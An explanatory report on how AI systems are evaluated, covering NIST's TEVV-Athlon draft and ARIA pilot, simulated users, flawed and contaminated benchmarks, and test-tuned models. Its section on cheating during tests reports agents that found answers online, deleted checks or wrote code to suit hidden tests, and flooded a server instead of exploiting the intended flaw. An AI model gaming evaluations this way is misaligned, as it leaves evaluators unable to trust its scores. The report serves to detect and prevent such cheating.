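An average score can hide poor results for one group of people. This was the main concern of NFHA and the 17 other organizations that commented on NIST's benchmark draft in March 2026. They asked NIST to have evaluators of high-stakes systems test for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means that the system gives different outputs for identical inputs depending on a person's race, sex or other protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that outcomes are worse for one group, even if the system treats identical inputs the same way.

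The clinic could use a benchmark to check for disparate treatment by sending the assistant the same message under different names. Disparate impact is harder to test in advance. If the assistant works best with long, detailed messages, patients who write little English may get worse advice whatever name they use. To find this out, the clinic would need to know who its patients are and how they write.

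The groups proposed stricter standards for AI in housing, lending, healthcare and other high-stakes fields. These could include separate results for each protected group, documented human oversight and mandatory monitoring after release. They also wanted NIST to say what an organization should do when an evaluation finds harm, and to bring legal and compliance teams into the design of the test. NFHA had found in its own housing evaluation that the most consequential decisions were the early ones about what to measure and why. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so NIST could use it to recommend these steps but not to require them.

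### Can evaluators simulate the users?

Defenders of benchmarks can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that a test can include simulated people. A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person, such as a customer in τ-bench. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) builds on records of real general practice consultations and has a model play the patient, who is sometimes disoriented or gives vague and incomplete answers. With a simulator like this, the clinic could withhold the same symptom from all four assistants a thousand times without putting anyone at risk. It could also rerun the test with January's mix of questions. But it is hard to know whether simulated patients behave like real ones.

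Some developers have asked doctors whether their simulated patients are realistic. Two senior physicians who audited conversations from GPAgentBench-2K found the patients plausible and consistent with the records. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) made an existing patient simulator vaguer about symptoms, and three physicians who judged responses in 41 dialogues said that vagueness was a key part of what made them feel authentic. Reviewers of ten full dialogues still noticed oddities, such as patients who offered their own diagnosis. But real people sometimes do something similar, as when a participant in the trial by Bean and colleagues asked the chatbot, "Could this be related to stress?" Doctors know how patients talk to them, but patients may write differently to a chatbot.

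Comparing simulated users directly with people is a stronger check. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators dealing with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable ones. The simulators were too cooperative, giving more information up front and complaining less when something went wrong. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from the simulator based on GPT-4o. Telling one simulator about these differences made it resemble people less overall. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

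The clinic mainly wants to know which of the four assistants is best, so inflated scores might not matter if all four were inflated equally. The main study can't show whether inflation is equal across assistants, because its human participants all dealt with the same agent.

The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in four countries. With American participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and only 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. Chance probably explains some of this, because there were just three tasks at each level of difficulty.

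The study also supports the civil rights groups' concern about averages. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation also predicted results less accurately for the second group. A clinic that tested only with simulated patients could therefore miss both the gap in service and its test's lower accuracy for some patients.

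Simulated users can also react to mistakes differently from real users. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had agreed or disagreed with a user's belief, and had simulators write the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of disagreements and 8.2% of agreements. The main simulator, based on a GPT model, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its pushback depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a mistaken belief, the simulator pushed back 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. If that held at the clinic, simulated patients would catch many errors that real patients would accept.

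Huang used language models to judge which positions were correct and which replies counted as pushback, so the exact figures are uncertain. The results also varied by simulator. Another GPT model and two Claude models responded to disagreement more like real users, although they pushed back too often overall. Huang also cites the PRISM-X experiment, which found similar effects in participants and their simulated twins. Some simulators evidently capture some human reactions, but an evaluator has to check each one.

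The medical evidence is less encouraging. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the chatbots scored better, and their results varied less and correlated only weakly with those from real participants. *The Average Patient* (2026) suggests a reason. Across 17 models, simulated psychiatric patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same total score on a questionnaire. On most questionnaires, the simulated patients reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, whereas a real person might have severe insomnia but no loss of appetite. Basing the simulated patients on real symptom profiles reduced the problem.

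Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. They warn that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations, and that simulators need to be compared with human users in each setting. The CIRCLE paper also presents validated simulators, built on data from real evaluations, as a possible way to make its method cheaper. The clinic could reasonably use simulated patients to narrow its choice from four assistants to two, but it would need some real patients to check whether the simulated results were a reliable guide.

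## NIST's case for using several kinds of test, and its pilot

NIST's argument for combining tests starts from its definition of risk, which combines how likely an event is with how serious its consequences would be. A single test rarely measures both well. NIST uses this definition in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, and in its ARIA pilot.

Suppose the clinic's assistant gives the wrong opening hours in one conversation out of 50, which wastes ten minutes of the patient's time, and recommends a dangerous dose in one out of 10,000, which puts the patient in hospital for ten days, or 14,400 minutes. The average time lost per conversation is 10 / 50, or 0.2 minutes, for the first mistake and 14,400 / 10,000, or 1.44 minutes, for the second. The rarer mistake causes about seven times as much lost time. To estimate the risk, the clinic needs one test that finds serious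 failures, such as red teaming, and another that shows how common they are.

The framework divides risk management into four functions: governing (setting policies and responsibilities), mapping (working out where and how people will use a system), measuring, and managing. Testing belongs mostly to measuring, but what to test depends on the mapping. NIST also counts good consequences as impacts, so an evaluation that looks only for failures is incomplete. The clinic would also want to know, for example, whether the assistant gets some patients to a doctor sooner.

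NIST's web page *SI measurement and evaluation* gives a second reason. A trustworthy system needs several characteristics, including accuracy, privacy, reliability, safety and security, and each requires its own set of measurements. The clinic can't learn from a quiz on drug interactions whether the assistant protects patient records. The way to measure a characteristic can also change with the setting.

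NIST gives this advice without being hostile to benchmarks. It has evaluated AI systems since the late 1960s, starting with automated fingerprint identification. It has mostly measured accuracy and robustness, and it still runs tests of that type. In July it launched AITE, the program that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), and its NIST AI 800-2 draft is entirely about benchmarks.

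The third reason, which supporters of real-world testing share, is that some problems appear only when people use a system. Mark Przybocki told GovCIO Media that red teaming and field testing can reveal good and bad effects that evaluators do not know about beforehand. However, extra tests help only if they can detect problems that the other tests miss. If the clinic's benchmark, red teamers and volunteers all use English, three good results would be no evidence that the assistant can help patients who write in Spanish.

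### The TEVV-Athlon draft

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) but leaves each organization to choose its tests. On August 7, 2026, NIST released a draft method for choosing them, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2). The name recalls a decathlon, and an evaluation built with the method also consists of several events.

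The method has four stages. An organization first sets out its objectives and organizes the evaluation around them. Second, it defines what to measure and builds the tests. Third, it runs the tests and takes the measurements. Finally, it combines the results and examines what they imply for the decision at hand. The outcome is a "TEVV-Athlon", an assessment in which Events and Tools produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. The draft gives a constructed example and practical guidance on carrying out a TEVV-Athlon.

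The clinic might start with the objective that patients with urgent problems reach a nurse within an hour. It would then need to measure whether the assistant recognizes urgent messages and whether patients follow its advice to phone. One Event might be a scripted run of old messages, 40 of them urgent, and another might be a week in which volunteers describe 40 urgent problems in their own words. The clinic's Tools could include a grading guide and a questionnaire. The results would fill one Block on recognizing urgent messages and another on what patients do next.

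Suppose the assistant flags 39 of the 40 scripted messages but only 31 of the volunteers' 40. In the last stage, the clinic would read the nine volunteer conversations that the assistant failed to flag. If the volunteers didn't mention their chest pain until the third message, the clinic could have the assistant ask about such symptoms at the start. If they described the pain clearly and the assistant ignored it, the clinic should probably look at another product. With the scripted test alone, the clinic would have had no reason to investigate.

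Larry Marks, an adviser on governance, risk and compliance, writes in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026) that NIST, in its draft, recommends combining several complementary approaches instead of relying only on benchmarks, and recognizes the importance of real-world testing. It connects this to Goodhart's law, since a developer who optimizes a system for a particular benchmark may get a score that shows little about how the system will do in the real world.

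If a vendor knew that the clinic would buy whichever assistant did best on the old messages, it could tune its product to flag all 40 without making it any better with new patients. The volunteers' conversations would be harder to prepare for, but the vendor could adapt to those too if the clinic used the same scenarios every year. Using more tests therefore reduces the problem described by Goodhart's law but doesn't eliminate it.

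Marks is more worried that the law will apply to the framework itself. Companies like consistent procedures and auditors like evidence that somebody followed them, so a flexible method could turn into a checklist that people complete so they can say a system "passed TEVV". Marks has seen this happen with technology risk assessments, where an organization can get very good at proving it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk.

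A flexible method also has a drawback that Marks says little about. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates voluntary standards in the US, writes in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) that organizations build their own evaluations rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests. If each of the four vendors built an evaluation around its own objectives, the clinic couldn't compare their reports. A vendor could also choose objectives that its product already met.

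Marks suggests asking what the evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose those measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they didn't test. These are good questions, but a small clinic may not have anyone who can judge the answers. The clinic would do better to set the objectives itself and put all four products through the same TEVV-Athlon. The results would then regain much of the comparability of benchmark scores, at least within one purchase.

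NIST AI 200-2 is a voluntary draft, and its basic definitions are not yet settled. NIST asked for comments on how it defines testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and on kinds of testing that the method doesn't adequately address. The comment period ended on October 6, 2026, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version by early December. NIST's page on measurement and evaluation doesn't mention one, but this is weak evidence because the page still describes the US AI Safety Institute as new. The planned TEVV standard is a separate document, which NIST intends as an overarching framework for designing tests to fit particular systems.

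### The ARIA pilot

NIST tried combining tests in a pilot, ARIA 0.1, before it released the draft. Five organizations submitted seven applications for three scenarios, and NIST used model testing, red teaming and field testing (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing confirms that an application can do what its developer claims, red teaming puts it under stress, and field testing investigates how people engage with it in regular use. NIST planned to follow the same tasks through all three.

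The tasks were harmless substitutes for more dangerous ones. In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it had to respect dietary needs, which stood in for risks from personalization, such as harmful bias. Pathfinder, a travel planner, stood in for the risk that a model confidently states something false, such as driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu, an example from the red teamers' instructions. These substitutes made the pilot safe to run, but an application that withholds plot details won't necessarily withhold a patient's test results.

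Each scenario had guardrails, which were rules on what an application may and may not share. NIST counted a violation if the application released prohibited content or withheld permitted content. If only prohibited releases counted, an application that refused every request would have a perfect record.

The model tests were tiny benchmarks, with three scripted prompts for TV Spoilers, five for Pathfinder and eight for Meal Planner, and a single engineer typically ran them. The Pathfinder prompts were about a weekend trip from Gaithersburg, Maryland, to Baltimore's Inner Harbor, and included a question about how the plan should change for a friend in a wheelchair. Red teamers tried to break the guardrails in any way they could. Afterward, they reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort it took, and whether it was obvious when one had succeeded.

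Before each scenario, field testers had a "Free Play" session on a topic of their choice. They then did the task with their own TV series, diet or travel plans in mind, and rated the application for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and trustworthiness. NIST has described this arranged setting as "pseudo-real world conditions".

Seven annotators assessed 508 dialogues and made 1,582 annotations. They often found it hard to decide whether an application had broken a rule. In one set of judgments, annotators who reached the question about guardrail violations answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't determine the answer 111 times. NIST also reports a set of calibrated judgments, with 49 violations and 218 non-violations. Excluding undecided cases, the violation rate is 29% in the first set and 18% in the second. The pilot therefore doesn't give a single clear rate, even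 for something as seemingly simple as a spoiler.

According to GovCIO Media, NIST chose risks for the pilot that could arise in many sectors, and future versions would let agencies or industries adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk.

### How CoRIx turns conversations into a score

NIST combined the results in the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. Contextual robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance in various real-world settings and meet users' expectations there. In the pilot, CoRIx covered only the risk that an application was not valid and reliable, meaning that its output failed to meet the needs of its intended use. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk.

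CoRIx is a measurement tree, a type of metric that Greenberg, Hall and colleagues developed at NIST and describe in *Branching Out* (2025). The tree's leaves are individual answers and annotations. Each point above them summarizes the points directly below it, using a rule the designer chooses, up to a single number at the top. Anyone who doubts that number can trace it back to the answers that produced it.

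The design of a tree can change its overall score even when the data stay the same. Suppose a tree has four leaves, with values of 1, 3, 2 and 2. If the designer groups them in pairs, in that order, and averages at each step, the pairs score 2 and 2, and the overall score is 2. If the designer takes the highest value at each step, the pairs score 3 and 2, and the overall score is 3. If the designer instead puts the 1 in its own group and the other three together, averaging gives 1 and 2.33, for an overall score of 1.67.

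Greenberg and colleagues present trees for three of the pilot's combinations of application and task. They used annotations of 196 sessions and the opinions of 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, all converted to the 0–10 scale. Humans did all the grading.

For Application C, a meal planner, annotators scored the model test on five items at 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, which average 6.30. For red teaming, the annotators' score was 3.74 and the testers' own score was 3.05, which average about 3.39. For field testing, the corresponding scores were 3.56 and 2.03, which average 2.80. CoRIx uses the highest of these three averages as the total, which is 6.30.

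Greenberg and colleagues confirm that they use the maximum at the top of the tree, averages below it, and medians for some of the field-test results. The totals for the other two applications are also consistent with this rule.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Published total (highest) | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
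| B, TV information without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

NIST warns that comparisons between the applications are not meaningful because each did a different task. The table can't show that A is a better product than C, since C might have planned the trip to Baltimore well. Comparing the three tests of a single application is more informative. Red teaming produced the highest score for A, field testing for B and model testing for C, so any one kind of test would have missed the highest score for two of the three applications. This is the pilot's main evidence for NIST's advice, but it is weaker than it appears because the tests differed in what they counted as well as in how people used the applications.

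### Highest score or average?

Taking the highest score assumes that one bad result is enough to cause concern and that good results elsewhere can't make up for it. This is sensible for some risks. If the clinic's assistant scored 1 on medical facts and 2 in a field test, but 8 when red teamers tried to get at patient records, the average would be only 3.7, even though knowing medical facts does nothing to reduce the harm from leaked records.

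Averaging treats the tests as equally important and lets a good result offset a bad one. That might suit a clinic that wants a rough idea of overall quality, or that thinks the three tests are imperfect measurements of the same thing. Both rules also treat a 5 in model testing as equal to a 5 in field testing, though NIST hasn't established that the two are equally bad.

The highest score is more sensitive to random error than the average is. Suppose an application's true risk is 4 in all three tests, but each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the mean of the three scores would be 4, while the highest would be about 4.85. This overestimate grows as tests are added, so an organization that tests its product more thoroughly would tend to report a worse total. The evaluator could correct for this only by knowing how large the random errors are.

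On the other hand, a total based on the highest score might be harder for a developer to game than an average. NIST has published its scripted prompts, so a developer could train an application to answer them perfectly. If B's developer did that and changed nothing else, B's model-testing score would fall from 2.29 to 0 and its average from 3.38 to 2.61, but its total would stay at 4.29. If C's developer did the same, C's total would fall from 6.30 to 3.39, and it could fall further only if C also did better against red teamers.

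Greenberg and colleagues suggest that measurement trees could reduce gaming and contamination, partly because they make a metric more transparent and can include what happens to real users. This is plausible, but the pilot didn't test it. Transparency might even make gaming easier by showing developers which test to prepare for.

*Branching Out* defines a stricter way to compare trees that doesn't depend on the total. One tree ranks at or below another only if both have the same structure and rules and the first scores no higher at any point. If one application scores lower at some points and higher at others, neither ranks above the other. B and C could not be ranked this way even if they had done the same task, because C scored higher in model testing and B scored higher in field testing. This is less convenient for a buyer than a single ranking, but it keeps the choice between the highest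 score and the average from hiding a trade-off.

Choices further down the tree can matter just as much. Field testers' opinions of B came from five questionnaire items, which scored 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00. CoRIx uses the median, 5.00. Using the average, 3.33, would have lowered B's field-testing score from 4.29 to about 3.46. Red teaming would then have appeared to find the most risk, and B's total would have fallen to the red-teaming score of 3.55.

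NIST also decided after the testing which questions would count toward the score. It says future evaluations could decide this at the design stage, which would be better because evaluators who choose after seeing the data can end up with a result they like, even unintentionally.

### Why the tests disagreed

Application C's model-testing score was more than twice its field-testing score. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the users missed problems that annotators noticed in the model test, C has trouble with automated prompts sent one at a time, or the scripted prompts don't reflect how people plan meals.

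The prompts make the last two explanations fairly plausible. Seven of the eight asked for July 4th hamburgers and hot dogs, with complications such as a vegetarian guest, a nut allergy, celiac disease, or a wish for the food to be as raw as possible. Many people plan simpler dinners. The other prompt complained about a lack of cheese and asked, "Shouldn't that be included?" If C received this prompt without the earlier conversation, it had no recipe to refer to, and a low score would reflect the script more than C's ability to plan a meal.

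But the difficult prompts may also have exposed a real weakness. A person with celiac disease needs the right answer even if most users never ask the question. If only one of the 19 field testers had a serious dietary restriction, C could fail that person badly and still score well in field testing. NIST could tell these explanations apart by giving field testers the same dietary restrictions as in the script, or by rerunning the script as a continuous conversation.

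The scores may also differ because they are calculated from different inputs. CoRIx's model-testing score comes only from annotators, whereas the red-teaming and field-testing scores also include users' opinions and extra annotation items. Annotators scored five items in all three tests, including basic functionality, response quality and guardrail violations. On these five alone, C scores 6.30 in model testing, 3.41 in red teaming and 2.84 in field testing, so its pattern hardly changes. B scores 2.29, 3.74 and 2.88, so its field-testing score is no longer the highest. The published result for B therefore depends on the additional inputs.

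The gap between annotators' and users' scores in the field tests also needs careful interpretation, because the two groups mostly answered different questions. For C, annotators gave a risk score of 3.56 and users gave 2.03. Annotators judged whether C's information was out of date (5.12) and whether its answers contained unnecessary material (7.42), while users rated qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. Users may also have missed mistakes that the expert annotators caught.

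The score for superfluous material is also suspicious. It was 7.41 for A and 7.42 for both B and C, although the three applications did different tasks. A score that barely varies does little to describe any of the applications. Without this item, the annotators' score for C would be about 2.92, and the gap between annotators and users would shrink from 1.53 points to 0.89.

Both groups were asked about broken rules, and here C's users gave a higher risk score than the annotators, 3.33 against 2.50. But users answered on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If NIST spaced those answers evenly from 0 to 10, as the published scores suggest, someone who disagreed that C had ignored their dietary needs would add 3.33 points of risk. The users may therefore have meant that nothing was wrong, so their higher score doesn't show that they saw more rule-breaking than the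 annotators did.

Users rated B worse than annotators did, at 5.00 against 3.58. They gave it 0.00, the best possible score, for not revealing spoilers, but 5.00 for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. A 5.00 seems to be the middle answer on their seven-point scale, so they were probably lukewarm about B rather than angry. B may have scored this way because it avoided spoilers by saying very little.

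The clinic could easily run into this problem. An assistant that answered every question with "please ask your doctor" would never recommend a dangerous dose, so it would get full marks on a benchmark that only checked for dangerous advice. But patients would soon go back to phoning the clinic. Testing with people would reveal the problem quickly, although a benchmark could also detect it by including harmless questions that the assistant should answer.

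All these explanations remain guesses because NIST did not calculate margins of error for the scores. TV Spoilers had three prompts, so a different result on one could move an item's average by up to 3.3 points, more than the gap between B's model-testing and field-testing scores. Greenberg and colleagues note that C's high model-testing scores come from small samples and feed directly into its total. They consider the trees better suited to describing a system than to ranking it against others. For future versions, they are considering methods such as bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data and recalculates the score to see how much it varies. This would show how much of the difference between two tests could be due to chance, but it could not correct for a script that left out the questions people ask.

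## Does a benchmark score measure the ability it names?

A benchmark can leave out the questions people ask. An evaluator has to ask whether a score has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it names, before asking whether it predicts how a system will do in real use. Even a precise and repeatable score can reflect little more than memorized answers.

### Tasks that don't match the name

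*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language model benchmarks from six leading research conferences. For each paper, 29 experts recorded how it defined the ability it tested, chose its tasks and supported its claims. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and over a quarter included tasks at least partly because they were easy to get. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

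Convenient tasks can distort a score in ways that are hard to notice. A math exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it is little evidence of how the model handles large numbers. A task can also require skills that the benchmark isn't supposed to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a specific format. An assistant that knew the right dose but wrote "five milligrams" would lose a mark if the grading program accepted only "5 mg".

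Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability precisely, measuring its parts separately, choosing tasks that represent its whole range, and checking how much the answer format affects the results. Their figures describe what the papers reported, so a benchmark could be valid even if its paper didn't argue that it was. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. When two experts assessed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate.

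### Faulty grading

SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of AI programming, shows how a benchmark can have good tasks but grade the answers badly. Each of its 500 problems is based on a bug or request that programmers had already dealt with in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the programmers changed it. It passes if its changes satisfy a set of tests it isn't shown.

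OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 older problems and keeping the ones that seemed sound. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

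The auditors looked at problems that were likely to be faulty, so the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But 59.4% of the 138 problems they audited is about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If a model could not pass any of those, it could score at most 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Any further gains would increasingly have come from lucky guesses or from knowing the answers.

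The research group Epoch AI's page on how it runs the benchmark SWE-bench Verified now carries the label "Flawed". The group had previously estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%. Even without errors, the test would cover less than its name suggests. Brand and Denain, who reviewed it for Epoch AI, consider it one of the best public tests of coding agents but note that it consists mostly of simple bug fixes in well-known projects.

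OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Human-supervised AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, while engineers identified 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), a separate audit, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

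Some faults raise scores because the tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes. The best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, the agents' count implies that at least 8 points of its score came from broken ones, and the engineers' count implies at least 14.

Repairing a benchmark can change agents' scores a great deal, even though their abilities stay the same. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) gives pass rates before and after changes to Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The average pass rate on one task rose from 5% to 80%. On another it fell from 53% to 37%, because a fault in the old version had let the grader accept wrong answers.

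### Contamination

A model that has seen a question in training may repeat the answer without being able to work it out. Suppose a quarter of a benchmark's questions leaked into an assistant's training data, and the assistant gets all of those right and 80% of the others. It scores 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 80% = 85%, and would appear to beat a better assistant that scored 83% without any leaks.

Training a model on a benchmark can raise its score substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers trained one copy on 15,000 ordinary examples and another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of six benchmarks. The second copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the first.

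Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model trained on, so they have to look for signs that it memorized the test. OpenAI had GPT-5 try to get SWE-bench Verified answers from three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem. The Google model could reproduce a task's description and solution from its ID alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning drew on knowledge of a later version of the software.

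More recently, leaks have turned up in base models, which developers train on huge amounts of text before turning them into assistants. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing. After answering, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base sometimes wrote out the next questions in the test, in order, with their answers. In one programming test, it reproduced a typo and recited 96% of the problems along with their reference solutions.

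The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. But the researchers counted only exact matches, so they would have missed any question that a model had memorized in different words. The adjusted averages are good evidence that the original ranking was unreliable, but for both these reasons they don't measure the models' true abilities exactly.

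A clean result on a contamination check is much weaker evidence. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no existing method reliably detects every type of contamination. It is safer to prevent leaks by using new or unpublished questions, as NIST does in AITE.

### Tuning a model to the test

A developer can also raise a score without leaking any questions by training a model on similar tasks or on the format the grader expects. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and one way to detect it is to change the test slightly and see whether the score drops.

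MaxxBench does this with 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark that was itself designed to avoid problems with older benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's creators wrote its tasks from scratch, and its graders check what a program does, not how it is written. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

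The researchers think the models may have overfitted, learning the particular tasks better than the general skill. That is plausible, but the changes may also have made some tasks harder. Having programmers attempt both versions would help separate the two explanations.

Models that developers deliberately tuned for benchmarks provide more direct evidence. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compares seven of these models with the versions they started from, on three coding benchmarks. Overall, tuning reduced the share of correct answers from 52.4% to 43.1%. One small model had improved by more than 13% on SWE-bench, but its success rate at writing individual functions fell from 52.9% to 5.8%.

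About 47% of the new failures were format or parsing errors rather than lost ability, as when a model wrapped its code in extra text that the grading program couldn't read. The other 53% were real programming mistakes. A developer that reported only the SWE-bench result would have missed both problems, so a buyer should ask for scores on several tests, preferably including one the vendor didn't choose.

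### Cheating during the test

An AI agent with tools can sometimes find the answer to a test while taking it. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe what CAISI, a center at NIST, found when it searched the records of its own past tests. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator set it up. The agent may find the solution somewhere it wasn't supposed to look, or satisfy the grading program without doing the task.

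CAISI used language models to search the records and had people confirm each successful case.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Confirmed cases | Share of all test records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 problems) | Read a newer version of the code that included the fix | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 problems) | Removed checks or wrote code to suit the tests | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
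| CVE-Bench (15 tasks on known security flaws) | Produced the required effect without using the flaw | Several models | 4.8% |

In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a specific flaw to make a server hang. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the grader detected only that the server had stopped responding.

The shares are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases. They also combine results from several models, which hides differences between them. All five cases of code written to suit the SWE-bench tests came from o4-mini. They made up 1% of its 498 attempts, which could account for a one-point lead over another model.

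Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI reports that all 14 models in its Cybench records tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle, and none succeeded. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and NIST expects that more capable models may get better at finding new ways to cheat. Other evaluators have already seen larger effects. Scale AI, a company that tests models, found that scores fell by about 15% when it blocked access to a site that hosted many of the benchmarks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that, by the time of OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

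CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that evaluators read records of what agents did, using several AI reviewers to find suspicious cases and people to check them. It also recommends removing leaked answers, stopping agents from editing the files that grade them, and stating the rules clearly. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but in its hacking tests agents can install software and visit approved sites.

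These restrictions make a test less realistic. Programmers normally use the internet, so an offline test may underestimate what an agent could do at work. The clinic would face the same choice if its assistant could search the web. Looking up a drug's official label would be a normal part of the job, but finding the benchmark's answer key would invalidate the test. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers publish rules on such matters, because it discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators had not.

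### Averages that hide failures

A score can also mislead when the questions are fair, the grading is correct and nobody has cheated. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 tries in all, they averaged 85.8%.

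The researchers estimated this from six answers to each question. If a model gives c correct answers out of six, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. Six correct answers give a chance of 1, but five give 5/15, or a third. The researchers then multiplied the chances for the four variants. A model that made one mistake in 24 answers would therefore be 96% accurate on that family but score only 33% for consistency.

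So 85.8% does not mean that the models get one request in seven wrong. How the mistakes are distributed also matters. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its mistakes had been random, it would have been right on all 16 tries about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). The actual figure was 92.4%, because it tended to fail the same few questions every time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind on a single try but 29.4 points behind on getting all 16 right.

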